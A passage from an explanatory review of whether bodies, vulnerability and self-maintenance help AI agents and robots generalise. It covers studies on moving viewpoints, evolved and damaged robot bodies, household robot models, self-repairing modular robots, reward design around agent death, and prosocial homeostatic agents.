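The vulnerable copy could easily perform worst. A robot that sees and thinks worse when its charge is low has good reason to stay near its charger, much as the survival-rewarded agent in the four rooms stayed near one food source. It would then see less of each training building than the other copies, and might be less prepared for a new one. The experimenter should therefore record how much of each building the robots explore, and could run another trial with all four copies following the same routes during training.

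## Whether a body helps an agent generalise without any needs

A body could help an agent cope with unfamiliar conditions even if the agent has no needs. Suppose the parcel robot's battery never runs down and its wheels never break. It still sees each building through a moving camera, its shape and weight still affect how hard it is to steer, and what it learns may still work on a robot with a different shape. These advantages would come from having a viewpoint or a physical body, the weaker senses of embodiment. Researchers have tested these senses on a much larger scale than vulnerability.

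### A moving viewpoint

A camera that moves with the agent shows every object from many distances and angles, so the agent is less likely to learn something that is true of only one picture. It also shows where objects are relative to the agent. A parcel to a robot's left could appear anywhere on a floor plan, but it always appears on the left in the robot's own camera, so a movement learned in one corner of a room works in the others.

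Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained simulated agents to follow written instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In one experiment the agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on the bed. They were then tested on putting the other seven there, which required them to combine a familiar verb and a familiar object that had not been paired in training.

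| What the agent saw | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Flat grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the fixed grid and the 3D room. The centred view also hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember what it had seen. Hill and colleagues therefore tried a centred view large enough to show everything, and accuracy was 64%. The agents seem to have benefited from their constant position in the image, although each condition had only five agents and results on the grid varied widely.

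Another experiment tested the effect of movement. The agents had seen red objects and hats, but never a red hat. They then faced two objects and had to go to the red hat. Agents that could walk around chose correctly every time. A nearly identical network that had to answer "left" or "right" from a single still picture was correct 80% of the time. Hill and colleagues compare the moving agent's experience to data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures, such as cropped or rotated ones.

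The moving agent had other advantages too. It could walk up to the objects during the test and see them more clearly, and it learned from rewards, while the still-picture network learned from correct answers. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on the pictures from the moving agent's camera and tested on close-ups.

### Bodies that make control easier

The physics of a body can reduce what its controller has to learn. The parcel robot stays upright whatever its program does, because it has four wheels and a heavy battery near the floor. If it had a single wheel, it would have to learn to balance before it could deliver anything, and it might have to relearn this on a slippery floor.

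In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) studied this effect by evolving simulated bodies, each with a round head and up to ten limbs. Each run began with 576 random bodies that learned to move by trial and error. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies and copied the most successful one with a small change, such as an extra pair of limbs. The offspring had to learn to move without inheriting any of its parent's learned behaviour. Each run covered about 4,000 bodies, each with 5 million steps of practice.

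Gupta and colleagues evolved some populations on flat ground, others on terrain with hills, steps and rubble, and a third group on the same rough terrain with a box to push to a target. They then took the ten best bodies from each setting and trained new controllers for them on eight tasks, including climbing a slope and moving a ball. The box-pushers' bodies did better than the flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight tasks. With a fifth of the training, the bodies from both rough-terrain settings had a larger advantage over the flat-ground bodies. All the controllers started from scratch, so these differences came from the bodies.

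Later generations also learned faster. Within ten generations, the best bodies needed half as long to reach a given level of performance, although the program had selected them only for their performance at the end of practice. Over the same period, the bodies became more stable and used less energy for their weight. Gupta and colleagues propose that stability and efficiency make a body easier to control. Their evidence is a correlation, since they did not change a body's stability alone and measure the effect.

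The experiment measured how well and how quickly agents learn a new task in a given body. This is closer to adaptation than to out-of-distribution generalisation, because every controller practised each test task for at least a million steps. The benefit also depended on how well the body suited the task. Bodies evolved on rough ground without a box to move were no better than flat-ground bodies at moving objects. Because the flat-ground agents also had bodies, the results show the benefit of a suitable body but not of having a body at all.

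### Training on many bodies

A controller trained in one body can come to rely on facts true only of that body. The parcel robot might learn that running its motors for two seconds moves it one metre, which would be wrong for a robot with larger wheels. A controller trained on robots with many wheel sizes has to take wheel size into account.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested this idea with 1,012 computer-generated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in limb size, the number of knees per leg and how far their joints could turn. The researchers trained a separate controller for each robot. They then trained a single policy to imitate these controllers, and gave it a description of the joints of the robot it was controlling. They used 817 of the robots for training and kept the rest for testing.

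The policy's average reward on unfamiliar bodies was 18 when it trained on 5% of the robots, about 40 bodies, and nearly 30 when it trained on all 817. Collecting four times as many examples from the same 5% also helped, but further examples brought almost no gain, so the benefit of more bodies did not come only from having more data. In separate tests for each type of robot, performance on four-legged and six-legged robots improved little beyond about 100 bodies, while performance on humanoids, which fall over more easily, kept improving.

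The same policy controlled two real robots that it had never trained on, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree H1, though it did worse on the humanoid. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees, the robot walked with a steady limp.

These results concern generalisation rather than adaptation, but the policy received a description of each new body. An agent embodied in the strong sense could not rely on such a description, since damage to its body would make the description out of date. The simulated robots also walked only on flat ground.

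An animal doesn't practise in 817 bodies, but its body changes as it grows, ages and gets injured. A vulnerable robot might gain some of this variety from wear and damage. A designer could produce it more easily by randomly changing the robot's simulated body during training, with nothing at stake for the robot.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Engineers now train robot foundation models on combined data from many robots, homes and tasks. These large neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), at the American company Physical Intelligence, tested one such model, *π0.5*, in three homes that were not in its training data. It controlled wheeled, two-armed robots that put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer. The robots usually made good progress, but they sometimes couldn't open drawers with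 unfamiliar handles, and they sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

The model had about 400 hours of data from robots of this kind, collected in roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including stationary robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions or questions and answers. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), reports tests in which the researchers left out one source at a time and asked the robot to move particular objects.

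| Training data | Success with familiar types of object | Success with unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No stationary arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar types of object than with familiar ones, probably because the unfamiliar objects were easier to handle, so the useful comparisons are within each column. Web data made almost no difference with familiar types but helped with unfamiliar ones, presumably because a robot cannot fetch an object whose name is missing from its training data. Data from other robots helped with both.

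The three losses in the last column are 20, 45 and 63 points, which add up to more than the 94% that the model had to lose. The sources evidently worked together, so their contributions cannot be neatly separated. The comparison also understates the value of web data, because every version started from a model already trained on web images and text.

The contribution of the robots' own experience is harder to judge because every version of the model had some, but it was clearly not enough on its own. Black and colleagues trained one version only on data from the wheeled robots and another only on data from the test homes, and both did much worse than the full model. Even training on data from the test homes did not make up for the lack of data from other robots and the web.

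Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7* (2026), tested whether a successor model could fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms when all its folding data came from other robots, mostly much smaller ones. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators attempting the task with the heavy arms for the first time. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the smaller robot often approached it at an angle, so it did more than copy the movements in its data. Its success rate was generally 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90% on many tasks it had trained on.

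It is hard to be sure that a task is new to a model with so much training data. The same model learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of this task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the researchers searched the data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material from another laboratory's dataset. With only a general instruction, the robot did part of the task. It did much better when a person described each step.

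The robotics company Figure ran a larger test in September 2026, in which its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, Market Business News reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An otherwise identical model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and adds that no test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. So most of the robots' success in new homes depended on data from human bodies.

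Robots can be much more reliable on a single chore. Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot folded laundry with a 99.1% success rate in homes it had never entered, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). It first learned basic skills from people wearing gloves with sensors that matched those in its hands.

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 to imitate demonstrations, with no reward for keeping the robot charged or undamaged. Its performance in new homes shows that an agent can generalise to some degree without bodily needs. Such needs might still improve on that performance, but the experiments on agents that have them did not make this comparison.

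### Varied data or a body

A moving camera, a fleet of different robots and a hundred homes all provide varied data. The variety may explain the generalisation, in which case a body is useful only for collecting such data.

Several experiments changed the variety of the training data but kept the agent's body the same. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on data from between 3 and 104 locations, and set the training length so that every version saw the same number of different examples. Versions trained on more locations generally performed better in new rooms, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one whose training had included the test rooms.

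Ai and colleagues made a similar comparison by training one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks that were new to both.

Hill and colleagues found the same pattern with a first-person agent that learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box". The agent always chose between two objects. After learning the rule with 6 objects, it was right only 40% of the time with new ones, which is worse than guessing. After 40 objects it was right 60% of the time, and after 100 objects, 78%. A first-person viewpoint was evidently not enough for the agent to generalise without a variety of objects to learn from.

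Some benefits do not come from variety. The centred view on the flat grid helped by making the agent's pictures more alike, since the agent always appeared in the same place. In the experiment with evolved bodies, some bodies made learning easier even though all the agents practised the same eight tasks for the same length of time. A viewpoint and a suitable body therefore both help, though a designer can provide the advantage of the viewpoint by re-centring an image.

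An agent can also learn from data collected by someone else's body. *RDT2* describes a robot model trained on more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's humanoids learned to navigate cluttered spaces using only first-person videos of people.

An agent with its own body might still have one advantage over one that learns from recordings, because it can choose what to look at next. If the parcel robot cannot tell whether a door is open, it can move to get a better view. π0.5 had no such choice when it learned from demonstrations, and it still generalised to new homes. Choosing is therefore not essential, but it could make learning more efficient.

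A yoked control could measure this benefit. One copy of the parcel robot would explore twenty buildings, while a second copy learned from the first copy's camera images, movements and rewards without moving. Both would then start work in a new building. If they did equally well, the first copy's body would have mattered only as a source of data. If the first copy did better, the experimenter could check whether it had spent more time on things it found hard to predict.

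### What models without bodies can do

The network given still pictures in Hill and colleagues' experiment is a modest counterexample to the claim that generalisation requires a body. It could not move or act, yet it reached 80% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Language models are a much stronger example. They have no body and no viewpoint in a physical space, but they combine skills across a huge range of subjects. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a model that can translate English into French and write JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Such a model can produce a French translation in JSON without examples of that combination. When the company released π0.7 in April 2026, it said that language models had this ability and that earlier robot models had not shown it to the same extent.

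A model without a body can help a robot generalise. π0.7 can use an image generator that shows what the scene should look like after the next step. The generator first learned from pictures and videos on the web, and Ai and colleagues then trained it further on robot data. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data contained only the reverse task. The generated images were critical to its success.

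These models learn from text and pictures made by people, who do have bodies. A language model may know that a full cup spills because many people have spilled one and written about it. This is a good reason to think that somebody's bodily experience matters. But a defender of embodiment who objects on these grounds accepts that an agent can get that experience second-hand, and so gives up the claim that the agent itself must have a body.

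A better reply is that success on digital tasks does not show what an agent needs in open physical settings. A written task usually includes most of the information required to solve it, and a program can often undo a mistake. In a kitchen, a robot's own arm may hide the spill it is wiping, and the robot has no written description of how hard to pull a particular drawer. Black and colleagues found some support for this reply when they used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to choose each next step for their robot from a list of common ones. It did worse than every alternative they tried, including versions of π0.5 trained on less data. Newer language models would probably choose better. Even so, GPT-4 only had to name the steps, and a model trained on robot data still had to carry them out.

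An agent needs a body to fold a shirt, but the evidence increasingly suggests that it does not have to learn through that body. The policy for walking robots worked on real machines it had never controlled, and π0.7 folded shirts with arms for which it had no folding data. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026) introduced a model that can operate unfamiliar two-armed robots without demonstrations from them. All these systems learned from data about bodies in motion, so none of them acquired physical skill from text alone.

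The π0.5 experiments also don't show how well an agent copes when its body changes during the job. Their household tasks lasted up to about 15 minutes, and in that time a robot's joints hardly wear and its camera stays clean. A robot that worked unattended for months would have to generalise to new rooms while its sensors and motors slowly became less reliable.

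## What it takes for an agent to maintain itself

A robot that wears out with use has to reach its charger, avoid accidents, cope when a part fails and, if nobody comes to fix it, repair itself. "Self-maintenance" can refer to any of these abilities, and a robot that has one may lack the others.

### Five levels of self-maintenance

| Level | Test | Something that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating a variable | Disturb the variable and see whether it returns to its range | A thermostat |
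| Avoiding harm | Put a hazard on the agent's usual route and see whether it changes course in time | A robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs |
| Working despite damage | Break a part and see whether the agent finds another way to do its job | A dog that learns to walk on three legs |
| Repairing damage | Break a part and see whether the agent restores or replaces it | A salamander that regrows a leg |
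| Producing its own parts | Supply only energy and raw materials, and see whether the agent keeps making what it consists of | A bacterium |

A thermostat reaches only the first level, and it barely counts as self-maintaining because it regulates the room's temperature rather than its own condition. A cold house usually doesn't damage the thermostat, and the thermostat would keep switching the boiler on and off while its own wiring corroded.

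A self-charging vacuum cleaner regulates its battery charge, which it depends on to run. Many models also have sensors that detect drops, so they avoid falling down stairs. They generally do not go beyond this second level of self-maintenance. If a sock jams a wheel, the machine stops and alerts its owner, who has to clear the jam. The owner also empties the bin and eventually replaces the battery.

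An agent need not acquire these levels in order. A robot with a self-healing skin would repair some damage without sensing it, and might still drive off the top of the stairs. Some soft polymers re-form their broken bonds after a cut, although many need someone to press the edges together or warm them. Man and Damasio proposed using materials like these in their vulnerable machines.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" (self-production) in the early 1970s for the organisation they thought distinguished living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which in turn keep the processes going and form the system's boundary. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. None of the robots described here produces itself in this way.

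*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* appeals to autopoiesis (self-production) when it argues that embodied agents have a basic drive to persist. But an agent could meet the paper's broad definition of homeostasis just by avoiding harm well enough, without being able to repair or produce anything.

### Walking after losing a leg

Robots reached the third level about 20 years ago. Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* covers a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. The robot could work out the shape of its own body by making test movements and looking for a simulated body that would have produced the same sensor readings. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its simulated body and used it to find a new way of walking.

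In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues showed that a robot could recover from damage without diagnosing it and without anything resembling pain or hunger. They gave a six-legged robot a large library of gaits computed in advance. When a leg failed, the robot tried a few promising gaits and kept one that worked, typically in under two minutes.

Newer controllers adapt within seconds. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots. Unlike the walking policy for 1,012 robots, this policy receives no description of its body. It infers its body from the results of its movements, using many seconds of memory, while most walking controllers use a few tenths of a second. On ten unfamiliar simulated robots, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot. A version that knew the robot's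 dimensions but had a short memory scored 0.78.

Liu and colleagues then damaged real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged Unitree Go2, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs within two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place before switching to large thigh swings that moved it along. This took seven or eight seconds according to the paper's text, but tens of seconds according to a caption. Neither situation had come up in training. In the hardest test, the robot had to walk on two legs without ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third, because its memory of the failures carried over between attempts.

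In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built a robot from modules that can each move alone. Every module has its own battery, motor, sensors and circuit board. They trained a policy on simulated examples from an intact five-module robot and three versions with modules missing. They then cut a real robot in three ways that had not appeared in training, the last of which left a single module. In each case, the new policy moved the robot further than the original walking policy did. The new policy received no signal that modules were missing and kept sending commands to them.

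Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) says that these machines can survive being chopped in half, in the sense that the pieces keep moving. According to Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*, the senior researcher, Sam Kriegman, said each module has a "metabolism", apparently meaning its battery. People charged the batteries, bolted the modules together and would have had to reattach any that came off. The policy ran on a separate computer that communicated with the robot over WiFi, so no blow to the robot could have damaged its decision-making. However, Yu and colleagues say that the policy is small enough to run on board.

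Recovery from damage also depends on what happens between attempts. If a person stands the robot up after every fall, a bad attempt does little harm. Kim (2026) removed this help in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*. A simulated six-legged robot lost a whole leg, lost the end of a leg or had a leg's joints lock. It then tested up to ten gaits for 0.75 seconds each, starting each test from wherever the last movement had left it. It chose gaits that it predicted would keep working, and marked down uncertain predictions.

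Across 108 test cases, the final gait scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the gait from a comparison method inspired by Cully's. Near-total failures were 27.8 percentage points less common. But scores remained low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg. The program also did not have to detect the damage, because Kim specified the type of damage and which leg it affected.

Kim also compared the method with keeping the old gait, which still worked fairly well when the joints of one leg had locked. Testing alternatives led to a final gait that was 0.098 better, but average quality over the whole recovery, including the tests, was 0.035 lower, which could be due to chance. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect stress to make an agent explore, but an injured robot that can still limp may be better off limping until it reaches safety.

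None of these walking robots has a homeostatic or entropy drive. Their designers rewarded or selected gaits for qualities such as speed, direction, stability and low energy use. An agent can therefore keep working despite damage without a drive to preserve itself. Researchers don't know whether such a drive would help, because they have mostly tested homeostatic agents on the first two levels. For instance, the occupancy-driven quadruped that walked to its food had four working legs throughout.

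### Robots that replace their own parts

Lipson, who worked on the 2006 robot, has since helped to build machines that can replace a part. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) define the term by two conditions. A robot must grow using only its own abilities or those of robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

The robots are built from Truss Links, which are bars with a magnet at each end. Each link weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, six links joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, and these combined into a flat shape that folded into a triangular pyramid as it crawled off a ledge. The pyramid then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a 10-degree slope.

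The repair experiment began with a tetrahedron whose walking stick, one of its links, had "died". When a link's battery is nearly empty, it contracts and lets go, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death. The robot first attached itself to a fresh link, and the dead one then dropped off and rolled away. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the replacement and was using it after a little over six minutes. This passes the test for repairing damage, at least to the body.

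In every physical experiment, a human operator controlled the links from a keyboard, deciding when to send each command or start a prepared sequence. The robot also depended on its surroundings, since it could not have picked up the new link without the slope. To fold the first tetrahedron, Wyder and colleagues adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls, and they first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. They also used one tetrahedron to lift another into shape. After 61 trials with different arrangements, they settled on one that worked in three of ten attempts.

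To find out how hard these steps were without an operator, the researchers simulated 2,000 runs in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of runs and the tetrahedron in none. The researchers still suggest that links acting at random could eventually "grow" on their own. That may be true, but zero successes in 2,000 runs is compatible with any chance of a tetrahedron forming in a run from zero to about 0.15%.

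The comparison with metabolism is also loose. A cell breaks down food and builds its own molecules from it, whereas a robot made of Truss Links adds finished machines, each containing more than $200 of materials, and does not produce its own parts. The robot also has no drives, homeostatic or otherwise, because the operator supplied its goals.

### What death costs under four objectives

Being able to avoid harm or replace a part keeps an agent alive only if its objective gives it a reason to do so. In reinforcement learning, a terminal state is usually worth zero because no rewards follow it. Whether the agent does better by continuing therefore depends on whether it expects its future rewards to add up to more or less than zero.

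Suppose the parcel robot's charge is exactly at its set point and the robot is standing beside the lift shaft. If it carries on, its charge will be 0.1 away from the set point from the next step onwards, because no robot can keep its battery perfectly level. As before, the drive is D = x², k = 100 and γ = 0.9. Jumping into the shaft kills the robot at once and brings no reward or penalty.

| What the agent receives | If the robot carries on | Return from carrying on | Effect of jumping |
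|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reducing the drive | −1 once, then 0 | −1 | Gains 1 |
| Penalty of 100 × D at each step | −1 at every step | −10 | Gains 10 |
| Bonus of 1 for each step alive | 1 at every step | 10 | Loses 10 |
| Maximum occupancy, with three safe actions | About 1.1 at every step | 10.99 | Loses 10.99 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the signs can be compared between rows. The signs show that two common ways of rewarding homeostasis give this robot no incentive to stay alive.

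Drive reduction rewards only improvement. If the drive starts at D₀ and settles at D̄, the return is k(D₀ − D̄), which is close to zero for an agent that is already satisfied. A hungry robot at x = −0.5 with a charger beside it can expect a return of 100 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 24. It would lose that return by dying, so, oddly, it has more to lose than a full robot.

This objective does discourage deaths that are preceded by a change in the robot's internal variables. A robot that lets its charge fall from 0 to −1 loses 100 in reward, before discounting. That can be enough to keep an agent fed, but it doesn't discourage a robot with a full battery from falling down the lift shaft, because the fall never affects the drive.

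A penalty at each step is worse, because the agent can end the penalties by dying. Earlier, this penalty led to the same best policy as drive reduction, but that result applied only to agents that stay alive. More generally, adding a constant c to every reward raises an immortal agent's return by c/(1 − γ) whatever it does, so its best policy stays the same. An agent that can die collects the constant only while it lives, so the constant affects how much return it loses by dying, even if the designer didn't intend this.

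Designers often solve this problem by giving the agent a bonus for staying alive. Liu and colleagues rewarded LocoFormer for moving at the requested speed, penalised strained or jerky movement, and added an "alive reward" of 1 at each step. In the example above, a bonus of 1 would cancel the penalty of 1, so the robot would get the same total reward whether it lived or died. The bonus has to be larger than the average penalty the agent expects. A designer can also penalise death itself, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did for their active inference agent.

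These calculations weaken one step in the argument from mortality. The robot with the penalty can die, drifts towards death and has a homeostatic objective, yet its best policy is to jump. Mortality leads to self-preservation only if the agent also values staying alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues fill this gap by adding empowerment, which is zero in a terminal state.

The same arithmetic might help explain why some hungry agents in EVAAA's maze test let themselves die. An agent that expects only to get hungrier expects only negative rewards, which stop when it dies.

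### Learning to survive by dying

An agent that learns by trial and error usually learns the value of a terminal state by entering it. Yu and colleagues trained one policy per design for a million time steps, in rounds that lasted at most 1,000 steps and ended early if the robot fell while walking. Each design therefore went through at least 1,000 rounds, whereas a mortal agent has only one.

In this kind of training, the policy persists after each simulated body fails. LocoFormer also keeps its memory from one fall to the next, which is an excellent design for a robot with someone nearby to pick it up.

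Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible an event is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid. Death is the extreme case because no effort by the agent can undo it, even if a technician could restart the machine. By this measure, a reset repairs the agent completely without taking any of its time or energy.

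Resets also make learning easier in ways that have little to do with death. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) survey agents meant to keep learning throughout a single life. They point out that a reset can refill resources, undo the agent's changes to its surroundings and rescue it from a bad position. It also lets the agent practise repeatedly from the same starting point. The end of a round can also signal when to consolidate what the agent has learned.

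Researchers often choose settings such as the learning rate by running an agent through many complete lives and keeping the values that worked best. This gives the final agent another advantage that is easier to overlook. It benefits from information that a creature with one life could not have had, even if the reported experiment covers only a single uninterrupted life.

Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they would like such an agent to have, including learning without resets, keeping old skills while acquiring new ones, and remembering events whose consequences come much later. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten. They call the list opinionated, and an agent could presumably maintain itself without several of the properties. But it is hard to study mortality in an agent that needs resets to learn.

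Two methods in the survey offer partial solutions. Leave No Trace trains a second policy to return the agent to a state from which it can try again. The agent avoids actions that this policy probably could not undo, so it relies less on people to reset it. LiSP uses a learned model to keep simulated walking robots away from places they could not get out of. Its robots kept going without resets when their target speed changed, but they were given recorded experience and their reward function in advance.

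Animals don't start life as beginners either, since evolution has given them some of the preparation that a simulated agent gets from repeated resets. On this view, it is reasonable to train a policy through thousands of simulated deaths and then put it in a robot that gets one life. The robot's caution would then come from the training of expendable copies rather than the threat of its own death.

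### One life without a reset

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an agent that learns during a single simulated life, to study language in a speaker whose words affect how long it lasts. In their terms, a system has synthetic linguistic agency if it has a continuing body, takes part in exchanges that change both sides, and can lose its ability to continue.

The agent starts with a health of 350, which can only fall. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a polite or businesslike request. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse while appealing for protection, or say nothing. Answering uses more health than appealing without answering, and silence uses none. If the partner agrees to protect it, the agent avoids four rounds of ageing. Damage grows as health declines, and the life ends permanently when health reaches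 zero.

The reward is a form of drive reduction. Let R(h) be the number of further encounters that an agent with health h could expect to survive if it stayed silent and unprotected. The drive is the difference between R at full health and R now, so the reward is

r = R(hₜ₊₁) − R(hₜ)

Here sudden death does count, because it takes R straight to zero. The agent picks the action it expects to leave it with the most remaining life after the next encounter. Looking only one encounter ahead matters because, without discounting, the rewards over a whole life add up to −R(h₀) however long the agent lasts.

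Over 60 encounters, the agents learned which approach worked after which style of request, and none of them died. This was possible because Chen and Chen gave them the exact rules of their own bodies, including how much each kind of damage would shorten their lives. The agents had to learn only how their partners would respond, so the experiment avoids the problem of learning about death.

Chen and Chen then took 200 of these experienced agents, and another 200 as a check, and continued each agent's life under three sets of rules. In the mortal version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the reset version, the agent took damage in each encounter and then regained its health. In the third version, its health never changed.

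| Effect | Mortal | Reset | No damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right wording raises the chance of protection | Yes, by about 30 percentage points | The same | The same |
| It leaves the agent with more expected life straight away | Yes, by about 0.3 encounters | The same | No |
| The benefit lasts into the next encounter | Yes | No | No |

Over 40 further turns, mortal agents that used what they had learned about particular partners and styles survived 1.3 turns longer than agents that pooled all their experience. The gain was 1.0 turn in the second group.

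Much of this follows from the rules, because no benefit to an agent's health can carry over if the program restores its health after every encounter. More informatively, the mortal agents' choices depended slightly more on their current health. When their health changed, they shifted about 1.6 percentage points more probability between actions than the other agents did. But the agents in the other two versions also pursued a reward that ignored health, so mortality was not the only difference. All the agents had learned about language before the versions diverged, so the experiment cannot show whether mortality helped them to learn.

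The authors acknowledge several other limits. They tested a single set of parameters in one scripted world, with no human participants. The agent's body has one variable, never recovers and follows rules that the agent knows. They also say that their agent falls short of the stronger physical case, in which the environment can degrade an agent's sensors, actuators and decision-making in ways that nobody specified. In terms of the five levels, the agent avoids harm by persuading others to protect it, but it cannot repair or produce anything.

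To compare the three versions fairly, the researchers saved each adult agent and ran copies of it from the same moment. This raises a further difficulty, because an agent they can save and copy dies permanently only if they choose not to restore it. The same is true of any program on an ordinary computer, even if death is permanent within its simulated world.

### Hardware that dies with its program

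Mortal computation would make a learned program difficult or impossible to copy. Geoffrey Hinton used the phrase in 2022 for computing in which the program works only on the particular hardware that learned it. Ordinary digital chips are designed to run the same program identically, so the program can outlive any one chip. Hinton suggested giving this up for hardware that might be much cheaper and use far less energy. Each device would learn to use its own irregular components, so its knowledge would be useless in any other device.

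If the parcel robot had a controller like this, a backup of its connection strengths would not restore it, because the replacement chip would respond differently. Heat or a knock could also directly change how it makes decisions, as embodiment in the strong sense requires. The modular robots' policy, by contrast, ran safely on another computer.

The robot's knowledge could still outlast it, because a new robot could learn by imitating what the old one did in many situations, as an apprentice learns from a master. That would take time, and the new robot would probably miss some of the detail. Designers also could no longer train the robot in a simulator and copy the result into its body. It would have to do much of its learning in that body, and a fatal mistake would end the experiment.

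However, mortal hardware does not give an agent a reason to stay alive. If an agent ran on a chip whose program cannot be copied and faced the penalty from the lift-shaft example, its best policy would still be to jump.

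## Whether vulnerable agents come to help one another

Being able to die does not give an agent a reason to keep itself alive, so it is hard to see why it would lead the agent to protect its neighbours. Christov-Moore and colleagues nevertheless expect vulnerable agents to come to care for one another. They argue that a capable partner lets an agent do more, and that an agent able to represent its own body could represent other bodies in the same way. The most relevant experiments use very small simulated worlds, and most of the helping in them comes from something the designer put in the agent's objective.

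### Three reasons to help

Suppose the parcel robot finds a second robot stranded with a flat battery and pushes it to the charger. There are three possible explanations.

| Explanation | In the parcel robot's case | When the help would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Helping pays | The second robot opens doors that the parcel robot cannot | When someone props the doors open |
| The objective includes the other's need | The designer added the second robot's battery deficit to the parcel robot's own | When the second robot has enough charge |
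| Helping is a by-product | The stranded robot lies between the parcel robot and the charger | When it lies anywhere else |

The behaviour is prosocial in every case, but an experimenter can tell the explanations apart by changing the circumstances in the last column.

Some researchers call helping "intrinsically motivated", but the phrase has more than one meaning. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci use it for doing something because it is satisfying in itself rather than for a separate result. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) adopts this definition for robots. By this standard, a robot that helps another in order to get doors opened or to clear its own path is not intrinsically motivated to help. The robot whose drive includes the other robot's deficit comes closest, because its objective directly rewards the other's recovery.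 Helping also relieves the robot's own drive, which a sceptic could call its only motive, but the experimenter cannot remove that benefit without also removing the other robot's need.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on how likely the world is to move from one state to another. A reward for relieving hunger depends on neither, so they would call it extrinsic whether the agent relieves its own hunger or another's. This definition is useful for classifying formulas, but it does not distinguish caring about another agent from needing that agent. Neither definition implies that a motive arose without a designer.

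### Feeding a partner

In 1997 Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys separated by mesh would share food when only one could reach it. Yoshida and Man simulated this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

The simplest of the three worlds has two agents. The "possessor" has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its "partner", which cannot act. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it gets food, and a hungry one stays hungry until it eats. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the round ends for both.

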